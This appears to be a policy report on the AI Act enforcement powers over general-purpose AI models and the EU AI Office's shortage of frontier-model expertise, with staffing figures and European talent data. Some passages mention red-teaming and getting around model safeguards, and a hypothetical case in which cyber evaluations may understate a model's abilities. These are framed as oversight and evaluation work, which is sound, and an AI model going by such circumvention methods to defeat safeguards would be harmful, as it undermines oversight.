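# The shortage of frontier AI expertise in EU institutions, and where that expertise is concentrated

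## What expertise does supervising frontier AI require, and which EU bodies are meant to have it?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter concerns the large models that many of these products run on. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce that chapter. It can test the models, demand documents from their developers, require changes or a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI". To use them, the Commission needs people who understand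 how these models work and fail.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building, testing and securing them. The boundary moves as developers release stronger models. The Act instead uses two legal categories. The broader one is the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, requires "significant generality" and expressly includes models trained on very large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of the data without human labels. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI, which develops GPT-5, is its "provider"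 under the Act.

The narrower category is the GPAI model with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model enters the category when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it. Its provider then has extra duties, including evaluating the model and assessing its risks, such as the harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security that Marcelin mentions. This category is closer to frontier AI than the other, but the match is loose because the Commission can also designate a model for its impact.

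A model is also distinct from the product around it, and this distinction determines which authority is in charge. For example, ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT model that produces its answers is a GPAI model.

### Technical and governance expertise

Technical expertise is the ability to train, evaluate, attack or secure frontier models, or to judge others' work on these tasks. Engineers who have managed large training runs have it, as do security researchers who find ways around a model's safeguards. Governance expertise is the ability to use knowledge of frontier models to write rules, set risk thresholds, run investigations and make decisions. It includes deciding how much help to an attacker makes a risk "systemic", and what evidence that finding would need to survive a legal challenge. Having one kind of expertise does not guarantee having the other, so a good product-safety lawyer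 may not know which facts about a model matter, and a good machine-learning engineer may not know which of them amount to an infringement.

General AI skills are different from the skills needed to supervise frontier AI. A data scientist who forecasts electricity demand and an official who drafts letters with a chatbot both work with AI every day, but neither has had reason to learn how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Headcounts of "AI specialists" that include such people are a poor guide to a supervisor's ability to oversee these models.

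The powers the Act gives supervisors of GPAI models are the best evidence of the skills they need, because the Act contains no job descriptions.

### A case from first request to fine

In a hypothetical case, a provider releases a GPAI model with systemic risk and reports that the model solved only a few of the hacking exercises in the provider's own tests. The provider concludes that the model would give attackers little help. Officials in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, suspect that the tests understate what the model can do.

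Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request the documentation that the provider is already required to draw up, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

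A developer will answer a vague request with a table of scores. An experienced evaluator would ask how many attempts the model had at each exercise, whether it had a command line and the other tools a human attacker would use, and how much computing time it could spend. The evaluator would also ask whether the tested version refused because its safety training had taught it to decline hacking requests. Any of these factors can lower the score of a model that is capable of the task. To judge whether a developer's cyber evaluation understates its model's abilities, an official has to know all this before writing the request and has to recognise an evasive answer. This takes technical expertise, even before anyone in the Commission has tested the model.

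The AI Office needs governance expertise to decide which providers to ask for information, and when. Many large providers have signed the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments on how to meet the Act's obligations. According to Christoph, signatories can expect more trust under the Commission's guidelines, while other providers can expect more numerous and more detailed requests. He says the AI Office could ask every signatory early on to show how it keeps its commitments, which would give the office a baseline, or it could wait for something to go wrong. The first option produces far more technical documentation for its staff to read.

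*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if there is a systemic risk at EU level to investigate. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each Member State and advises on and coordinates the application of the Act. The second ground applies in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts whom the Commission selects to advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and may request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

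How far that access can go became clear only in July 2026. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission listed what it may ask for:

- the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces and that amount to the model itself;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and modify the state of the system while someone is interacting with it;
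- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

These terms are generous, but they also place a burden on the Commission. In a decision demanding access, it must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and it may set minimum values for response time and throughput (the number of requests the model can handle in a given period). Officials therefore need a test plan before they can examine the model's internals. In the invented case, a plan to give the model hundreds of attempts at each exercise is useless over a slow connection. To test the model without its refusals, officials need either a special version from the provider, or the weights and staff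 who can retrain a model. Anyone holding the weights also needs security engineers and secure computing to guard them against theft.

Outside experts can do much of this work, but someone inside the Commission still has to define the task, notice if the experts have tested the wrong thing, and take responsibility for the result. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even thinner than the small AI Office unit responsible for models with systemic risk.

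If the evaluation shows that the model solves most of the exercises when given proper tools and enough attempts, the next step is *Article 93*. In the European Commission's text, the article says the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request mitigation only where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. If the evaluators miss the problem, the Commission therefore has no grounds for asking the provider to mitigate it.

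The provider might now offer a filter that blocks hacking requests. People who can attack the filter would have to test whether it works, and people with governance expertise would have to judge whether it is enough, given that withdrawing the model would also hit every business that has built on it. If the provider offers such commitments in a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this mechanism with the settlement of competition cases. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the commitments fail or the provider breaks them, but it will learn of a failure only if somebody keeps testing.

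Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement, which is based on first appearance rather than a full investigation. An official who signs such a decision has to trust a technical judgement that colleagues made in days. It is hard to see how the Commission could get that judgement in time from experts it still has to find and contract.

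The last step is a fine, which *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. His lower ceiling of 1% for providers that refuse information or access appears to be a mistake, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists both refusals among the grounds for the 3% fine.

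The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In the invented case, the two sides would argue about whether the provider knew, or should have known, that its test settings kept the score down. That depends on what a careful developer would have done at the time, which only people close to current practice can say. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing, and the outside lawyers and technical experts it names can see the Commission's file under agreed terms, so officials should expect specialists to examine their test methods in detail.

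### Who supervises what

The Commission alone supervises GPAI models, through the AI Office, so no national authority can open a case like the one above. Member States supervise most AI systems. Each must designate at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can impose fines. Marcelin calls this a hybrid enforcement model and reports researchers' concern that its decentralised part, still the dominant one, could lead to uneven enforcement.

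The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the division of powers between the two levels. It has applied since 27 July 2026 and gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first is systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model. The original Act had already given the AI Office powers over these, and the Omnibus extends the group to cases where the two developers are separate companies within the same undertaking. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

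| Object of supervision | Supervisor since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPAI models, with or without systemic risk | Commission, through the AI Office |
| AI systems from the same company or group as the GPAI model underneath | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Most other AI systems, including those that one company builds on another company's model | National authorities |
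| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The exceptions all concern the first group of systems, those from the maker of the model. National authorities still supervise systems in this group that relate to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The legislators made these exceptions because some of these fields already have specialised supervisors.

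The AI Office's authority also generally covers only providers. If a developer builds an assistant on its own model and a recruitment agency uses it, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the agency.

The AI Office has the powers and duties of a market surveillance authority for these systems. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They receive reports of serious incidents, and when a national authority asks them to look into a suspected infringement, they have four months to say whether they will act. The AI Office is also responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they reach the market, although the Commission must give the testing to notified bodies, the independent assessors that national authorities have approved.

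The knowledge needed here overlaps only partly with that needed in the hacking case. An official who examines a recruitment assistant has to understand discrimination law and how bias enters a ranking, and a specialist in cyber evaluations may know neither. Christoph, writing while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, expected the additional responsibilities to worsen the AI Office's shortage of resources. Some of those responsibilities have yet to take effect, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027.

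### What the Act requires of the staff

Two articles cover staff and resources, and they differ considerably in precision. Article 64 covers the EU level. The amended version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* page requires the Commission to develop "Union expertise and capabilities in the field of AI" through the AI Office, and requires Member States to facilitate the Office's tasks. A third paragraph, added by the Omnibus, entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" to perform its duties and exercise its enforcement powers, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget negotiations. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency with its own budget and recruitment rules.

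The legislators were more specific in the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, where Recital 29 calls on the Commission to provide "a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no obligations by themselves, and Article 64 does not contain the words "permanent" or "technical expertise".

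A similar requirement for national authorities is binding. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's text, obliges Member States to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanently available staff. Those staff must have a thorough understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing, cybersecurity, personal data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. They must also know the existing standards and legal requirements. Member States must review these requirements every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The first report was due by 2 August 2025, and the next is due in August 2027. In this article, the Omnibus changed only the paragraph on guidance to companies.

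The list of required expertise in Article 70 suits authorities that check recruitment software or medical devices, and it does not mention evaluating or attacking large models. It binds authorities that have no power over GPAI models. The Commission has sole power over those models, but Article 64 does not name any skills it must have.

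## How many people in the EU institutions work on frontier AI?

The AI Office had 145 employees in six teams at the end of July 2026, days before its enforcement powers over model developers began. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) attributes this figure to a Commission official, who also counted 38 people in the AI Safety unit and 34 in the unit for regulation and compliance. The AI Safety unit, also called A3, assesses models with systemic risk and is the closest thing the EU has to a frontier AI team. A New York Times article of 27 September 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), puts the unit at about 40 people.

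Some of those 40 are not technical specialists, and some people with relevant knowledge work in other units or EU bodies. But about 40 is a better estimate than 145, because half of the AI Office works in units with other tasks.

### Headcounts from 2024 to 2026

When the Commission announced the AI Office on 29 May 2024, it planned a staff of 140. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that it still had to recruit about 80 of them, which implies that about 60 came from the Commission's existing AI team. A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* put the total at more than 100. By autumn 2025 it was more than 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

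In 2026, roughly two years after the announcement, the Commission first confirmed that its AI Office had passed 140 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, gave the number to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models. Her reply, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, also put the AI Safety unit at 40. That July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36.

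| Date | AI Office, total staff | AI Safety unit | Source and what it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2024 | about 60, with 140 planned | not given | Kroet: planned staff minus those still to be recruited |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | not given | data.europa.eu: "experts" in all six units |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer: all staff |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | over 40 | Pisonero Hernández: Virkkunen's parliamentary reply |
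| 28 July 2026 | not given | 36 | Stan: staff of "the evaluation unit" |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Soares: a Commission official |
| 27 September 2026 | not given | about 40 | Uuk, from the New York Times |

### Why the counts differ

The figures for the AI Safety unit differ by only a few people. Two resignations, a late arrival or a decision not to count assistants could explain the whole difference, so the figures are not evidence that the unit grew or shrank during 2026.

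Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people in the AI Office work on enforcement. She was counting people by task, whereas the official's figures in the same article put 72 people, about twice as many, in the two units that apply the Act to companies. Her estimate is plausible if she meant only those who supervise the developers of the most capable models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article from August 2026, uses the figure for that narrower group but attributes it to an AI researcher named Théophile Touzet. This is probably the same estimate with the wrong first name, in which case it does not independently confirm the figure.

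The office's total of 145 staff overstates the number of people who can test a frontier model by a factor of about four, and probably more. About 73 of the 145 work outside the two enforcement units, mostly on AI and robotics research, AI for societal good, innovation policy, and AI in health and the life sciences. The European Commission lists administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the staff, along with technology specialists, whereas data.europa.eu calls the whole team experts.

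A minimum figure can also stay the same while staff numbers grow. In May 2026 the Commission's web page still gave the staff as "more than 125", which would be correct whether there were 126 people or 145.

### Recruitment rounds and the 38 unfilled posts

The Commission announces posts long before anyone works in them, so it is easy to mistake announced posts for staff. Its call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024 and offered jobs as contract agents, who are Commission employees on a contract rather than permanent officials, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. Recruitment from that round was still under way in December 2024, when the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) opened two further calls. The March round and another in July 2024 together brought in 27 technology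 specialists, according to Transformer.

In 2025 the office also looked for temporary agents, who hold fixed-term contracts. A vacancy notice from the European Commission (2025), with a deadline of 2 June, offered such jobs in the regulation and compliance unit under the heading "Information Technology". The office has therefore recruited technical staff outside the AI Safety unit too.

That autumn the office said it would recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have raised its staff from at least 125 to at least 160. The following July it had 145. Either it hired fewer people than planned or some of the new hires replaced people who had left, and the totals don't show which.

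A larger plan followed in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the office wanted 53 more people to handle its upcoming enforcement tasks and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. By July 2026, the number under discussion was 38. This may be what remains of the November plan, or the two figures may cover different tasks.

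Press reports disagreed about the status of the 38 posts. AP wrote on 31 July 2026 that the EU was "now expanding" the AI Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. A day earlier, Soares had reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts, and that they depended on the 2027 EU budget.

The European Commission's recruitment papers support Soares. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract agent jobs during 2027, mainly in the AI Safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. The Commission reserves the right to adjust, postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. Applicants had until 8 September 2026 to enter a database, which officials will search whenever a job becomes vacant. Neither entering the database nor being invited to an interview entitles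 an applicant to a job.

These are probably the same posts as the 38, since both sets are for enforcing the AI Act and depend on the same budget, although the call does not give that number. On this evidence, the Commission has not filled them and cannot before 2027. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the Member States' governments, reached a provisional agreement on the 2027 budget on 11 November 2026. Both still had to approve it, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026), and a deal on the overall budget does not guarantee posts in one office.

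If the funding is granted and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units would grow from 72 people to about 110. Not all the new staff would be technical, because the recruitment call covers legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technology specialists. It does not specify how many of each the office will hire. The new staff would start on one-year contracts that can be extended to six years at most, whereas the preamble to the AI Omnibus calls for permanent personnel.

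The office has meanwhile continued to fill individual jobs. For example, the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) advertises a post in the regulation and compliance unit, with a deadline of 17 August. The total can therefore change by a few people even before the larger expansion is funded.

### What the AI Safety unit's staff can do

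Virkkunen told Müller that most of the AI Safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In a unit of 40, "most" could mean anywhere from 21 to 39 people, and a technical background could be a computer science degree or ten years of training large models. The emphasis on cybersecurity is natural, because Müller had asked after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised fears about its hacking abilities.

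The unit's work is wider than cybersecurity, however. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists five kinds of systemic risk that providers must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents;
- loss of control over AI;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation;
- threats to fundamental rights.

If the 38 people were divided evenly among the risks, each risk would have fewer than eight, including managers and assistants. A toxicologist or a specialist in persuasion experiments cannot easily stand in for a security engineer, so a unit of this size may depend on one or two people for a whole subject.

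The AI Office took on 27 technology specialists in the 2024 rounds, but they joined the office as a whole, and some may have left since. Together with Virkkunen's statement, this figure suggests that the office has between twenty and forty people with technical expertise relevant to GPAI models. This estimate is based on imprecise figures, and the number who have helped to build or test a frontier model is likely to be smaller.

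A few of the unit's members are known by name. The first was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, according to Transformer. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. Google is one of the developers the unit supervises, but most of its engineers do not build frontier models, so having worked there does not by itself show that Möller has frontier expertise. Grosse-Holz's background is more clearly relevant, because the institute does the kind of testing that the AI Act now lets the Commission do.

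At least two members of the AI Office left for UK AISI during 2025, according to their public LinkedIn posts, which Transformer found. It is unclear whether they worked in the AI Safety unit, but if they did, their departure would be a noticeable loss for a team of about 40.

In its call for 2027, the Commission wants to add technology specialists who would develop tests for GPAI models, run evaluations themselves and investigate possible infringements in teams with lawyers. It invites people with experience of large-scale training, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), the security of model weights, or AI chips and data centres. It also wants specialists in particular risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and forecasters who can estimate how AI capabilities will develop.

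That list covers most of what a demanding evaluation under Article 92 would need. The call requires legal officers to have two or three years of relevant professional experience, depending on their degree, but sets no such minimum for technology specialists and does not require them to have worked for a frontier developer. The office can therefore hire able people early in their careers, an advantage in a field where some of the best researchers are young. But 40 new contracts could also add much less experience than might be expected.

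### The two leadership vacancies

The Commission launched the AI Office without a head of the AI Safety unit or a Lead Scientific Adviser, whose role is to support the office's scientific work on models, including testing them. The office's other managers were in place by mid-June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). They included Lucilla Sioli, who leads the office, and Kilian Gross, who heads the regulatory unit. Both had already worked on AI at the Commission.

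*Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 19 December 2025 that the AI Safety unit had been without a head since the office's launch about 18 months earlier, and that Delescluse would now fill the post. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would take the job, but he evidently did not.

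The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the delay, pointing out that both posts were still empty more than 100 days after the office's launch. UK AISI, it argued, had hired people with over 50 years' combined technical experience at frontier laboratories in less than three months. The American AI safety institute had engaged Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety in a similar time. The comparison of hiring speed is fair, although neither institute was hiring people to enforce a law.

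Delescluse brought two decades of experience in digital policy, which a unit head who has to defend decisions against large companies needs. Because his expertise is in governance, the unit depends more on others for scientific judgement, and for his first seven months in the job the office still had no Lead Scientific Adviser.

That post took longer to fill. Transformer reported that applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate at the end of July 2026. By then the post had been vacant for about 25 months, 19 of them after applications closed. Both posts were vacant in August 2025, when the obligations for GPAI providers began to apply, and the adviser arrived days before the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

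Abate is a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford who works on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI. Verification means showing, where possible by mathematical proof, that a system stays within defined limits. He has also worked at Stanford University, the research institute SRI International and TU Delft. The European Commission mentions no job at a frontier developer in its account of his career, so the office will have to get recent experience of how these companies train and test their models from its other staff or from outside the office.

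### What other EU bodies have

The AI Office figures leave out everyone who works on AI elsewhere in the EU institutions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has the clearest role in work on frontier models. Virkkunen told Müller that ENISA supports the AI Office's parent department in the Commission, and according to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU had access to most of the latest models and that ENISA was among those testing them, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

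Neither official said how many ENISA employees do this work, or whether they examine the models' internals or only send exercises through an API. Regnier's remark shows that some testing takes place outside the AI Office, but it gives no number to add to the total.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own AI systems, may need staff who understand frontier models when an institution builds an assistant on one. The Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement describes the Supervisor's role but gives no staff numbers.

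The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The centre mainly helps enforce the Digital Services Act by examining the algorithms of large online platforms, such as those that recommend videos. Its data scientists know how to investigate a large company's software from the outside. That experience has become more relevant to the AI Act since the Omnibus gave the AI Office responsibility for AI systems on those platforms. But work on recommendation algorithms is not work on frontier AI, so the count should not include the centre's whole staff.

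In the Parliament and the Council, the relevant expertise is in governance. The Parliament's research service employs analysts who explain the subject to MEPs. They include Marcelin, who wrote its note on enforcing the AI Act, and Martina Prpic, whose briefing on AI and crime Uuk describes. The Council's secretariat helps Member States' governments negotiate laws such as the Omnibus. What these officials know about frontier AI can affect the rules both institutions adopt.

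## Where do Europe's frontier AI researchers and engineers work?

Tens of thousands of people in the EU research or build AI systems for a living, mostly in companies and universities. Probably few of them have worked on a frontier model, and labour-market statistics do not count those who have separately. The best figures cover a much wider group, so Europe can appear to have plenty of the expertise that the AI Office lacks.

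### What interface counted

The most detailed figures come from interface, a Berlin think tank, where Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026), in *Talent in, Talent out*, analysed about 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide. They found these people in a database of 616 million profiles, which the workforce data company Revelio Labs had assembled from public sources by September 2025. They then had a large language model sort the profiles into three tiers:

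- Tier 0: people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry, or people with an interest in AI who work in other fields;
- Tier 1: software developers and data scientists, who may use basic machine learning but do not develop advanced AI systems;
- Tier 2: researchers and engineers whose jobs directly involve developing, applying or researching deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) or similarly advanced methods.

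Germany has more than 17,000 people in Tier 2, the most in the EU and the fourth most in the world, excluding China, for which there is too little data. More than 3,000 work in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin, so about two thirds work elsewhere in the country.

The Netherlands has the most AI engineers in the EU relative to population, but not in total. Amsterdam has 2.46 Tier 2 professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 3.34 in San Francisco and 2.81 in Seattle. Desmarais (2026), in *Which European countries are attracting the world's top AI talent?*, incorrectly states that the Netherlands has the highest number of AI engineers in the EU.

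The AI Office has few AI engineers nearby, so most recruits would have to move. The text of the interface study does not mention Brussels. Munich, Amsterdam and Berlin are the only EU cities among the 25 in the world with the most AI professionals of all tiers, so Brussels and Paris are both outside that group. Luxembourg, where some EU institutions have offices, has 3.18 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, one of the highest rates in Europe, but that is only about 2,000 people, and most of them are probably not in Tier 2.

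### How reliable the figures are

The changes between interface's April 2024 and September 2025 counts are large enough to raise doubts about the method. According to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, the number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany, 87% in the Netherlands and 117% in Italy, and fell by 45% in France.

France may have lost AI researchers in that time, but a loss of almost half is doubtful, and so is Germany's 65% growth. There are signs of a weaker French job market. France issued 7.9% fewer long-term talent visas in 2025, and Schneider, who co-wrote the study, told Science|Business that French employers were hiring less. But *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026), an analysis by Revelio Labs, which supplied interface's data, finds that France still gains more tech workers from the US, on balance,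 than any other European country. Science|Business cautions that some of the fluctuations may come from the method.

Sorting people into tiers is one likely source of error. On a test set of 100 hand-classified profiles, the language model assigned the right tier 80% of the time. If 15 of every 100 AI professionals belong in Tier 2 and the model's mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong tiers, it would correctly identify 12 of the 15 and wrongly add eight or nine of the other 85. About two in five of the people it placed in Tier 2 would then not belong there. The real mistakes may follow another pattern, and Pal and colleagues consider the totals for countries and tiers more reliable than the label on any one person. Still, a figure such as 17,000 is better read as "in the low tens of thousands, or a little under".

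An earlier study from interface and the Brussels think tank CEPS, *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (Pal, Schneider and Nurski, 2025), compared the workforce in the same three tiers with employers' demand. It found that Tier 2 skills appeared in 24% of AI job advertisements, on average across 19 European countries, while only 15% of AI professionals were in Tier 2. The gap was wider in Austria and the Netherlands, where Tier 2 made up 32–38% of advertisements and 14–16% of the workforce. Many countries had fewer than half as many Tier 2 professionals as Tier 2 vacancies posted over a year.

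The ratio does not measure a shortage, as the paper notes, because not everyone is looking for a job and the vacancies were not all open at once. The researchers also classified people by their whole profile but advertisements by the AI skills listed in them, which may include skills employers would merely like to have. Even so, the comparison suggests that the Commission is looking for engineers in the part of the AI labour market where competition is strongest, which would add to its other disadvantages as an employer.

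### From AI engineers to people with frontier experience

An engineer who trains a neural network to spot scratches on car doors belongs in Tier 2, but she has probably never tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. She could learn with time, and engineers like her are a sensible group to recruit from.

Tier 2 also leaves out some people the AI Office needs. A security researcher who gets around a model's safeguards could easily count as a software professional, and a biologist who knows which laboratory steps are hard for an amateur might not appear in any tier. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss specialists in AI hardware, whom the Commission wants to hire for 2027.

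The word "frontier" adds to the confusion, because interface itself calls Tier 2 "frontier AI talent". *The talent paradox*, by the technology investor Prosus, applies the label even more broadly. It counts about 55,000 "frontier AI" researchers in Europe and about 50,000 in the US, out of some 325,000 AI professionals in each. These figures make more sense as counts of AI researchers of all kinds than of people who build frontier models, since Europe's is slightly higher but most of the leading models come from the US. The European count also seems to include the UK, since Prosus cites London's DeepMind as a European success.

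Broader definitions of AI talent make Europe look even stronger. The European Commission's web page for its report *Shaping and strengthening European AI talent* puts AI talent at 0.41% of the EU workforce in 2023, more than double the 2016 level, but this includes people who use AI skills in other occupations. EIT Deep Tech Talent Initiative's *Europe's AI Workforce*, a summary of older research by interface, reports that Europe has 30% more AI professionals per head than the US. Neither figure helps much in estimating how many people could evaluate a frontier model.

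At the other extreme, Digital Watch's *Silicon Valley fights over AI elite* cites an estimate that a few dozen to perhaps a thousand researchers worldwide are responsible for the most important advances in large language models. That group is too narrow for this report, because an evaluator does not need to have made such advances.

| Group | Size | Place and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals, broadly defined | about 325,000 | Europe, apparently with the UK | Prosus |
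| AI researchers | about 55,000 | Europe, apparently with the UK | Prosus |
| Tier 2: AI researchers and engineers | over 17,000 | Germany, September 2025 | Pal and colleagues |
| People who have trained or evaluated a frontier model | no published count | EU | none |
| Researchers behind the main advances in language models | a few dozen to perhaps 1,000 | worldwide | Digital Watch |

The row without a number matters most to the AI Office. Labour-market databases cannot easily supply that number, because professional profiles rarely show how large a model someone trained or what they tested it for.

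Computing capacity gives a rough idea of how small the group might be, since people learn to train the largest models where the largest clusters are. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI governance researchers, puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5%, against 75% for the US and 15% for China. If the thousand or so leading researchers were spread in the same proportions, about fifty would work in the EU. This is a guess based on two rough figures, and people in Europe can use computers in America. More than fifty people must be able to test frontier models, since testing takes much less computing power than training, but the number is probably much closer to fifty than to the tens of thousands in Tier 2.

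### The companies

Neither interface study breaks its figures down by employer. The models that companies have released are a better guide to where frontier work takes place. Pal and colleagues (2025) report that the UK, Germany and France are the only European countries that produced more than ten notable AI models between 2003 and 2024. The US and China each produced more than a hundred in about a decade.

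The French examples, including the language model Mistral Large 2, come from Mistral, which was founded in Paris in 2023. It is the EU company whose work most resembles that of the large American developers. One of its three founders had worked at DeepMind and the other two at Meta, which has run an AI research laboratory in Paris since 2015. American companies have drawn researchers away from European employers, but they have also trained people in Europe who later started companies there.

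The paper's German examples are the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model of the translation company DeepL. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion later founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which also develops image models. These companies have people with experience training large models, which is valuable to a supervisor. But a specialist in images or translation may have had little reason to test a model for hacking ability or loss of control.

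Mistral's presence in Paris shows how poorly Tier 2 reflects frontier expertise. By interface's count, Paris is not among the top 25 cities and France has lost much of its AI workforce. Yet a few dozen researchers at Mistral may know more about training a large language model than several thousand engineers in a higher-ranked city.

The American developers also have offices in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in Dublin, Paris and Munich, among other cities, and Google DeepMind has researchers in Paris. Such offices also employ sales staff, lawyers and lobbyists, so even a published headcount would overstate the number of researchers. Estimating how many people in the EU work on the models themselves would require the developers' staff numbers by office and by task. The AI Office could ask the companies for these, but it would probably have to rely on their goodwill, because such a request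 has little to do with whether a model complies with the Act.

### Universities and research institutes

Academic research is a European strength. In the 2025 study, Pal and colleagues cite an index that counts about 12,600 AI publications from Germany in 2023, 12,700 from the UK and 8,700 from France. Germany and the UK are also the only European countries in the top ten for authorship of the 100 most cited AI papers. But Prosus notes that no European organisation is among the most cited in the world, which suggests that Europe's good researchers are spread across many institutions.

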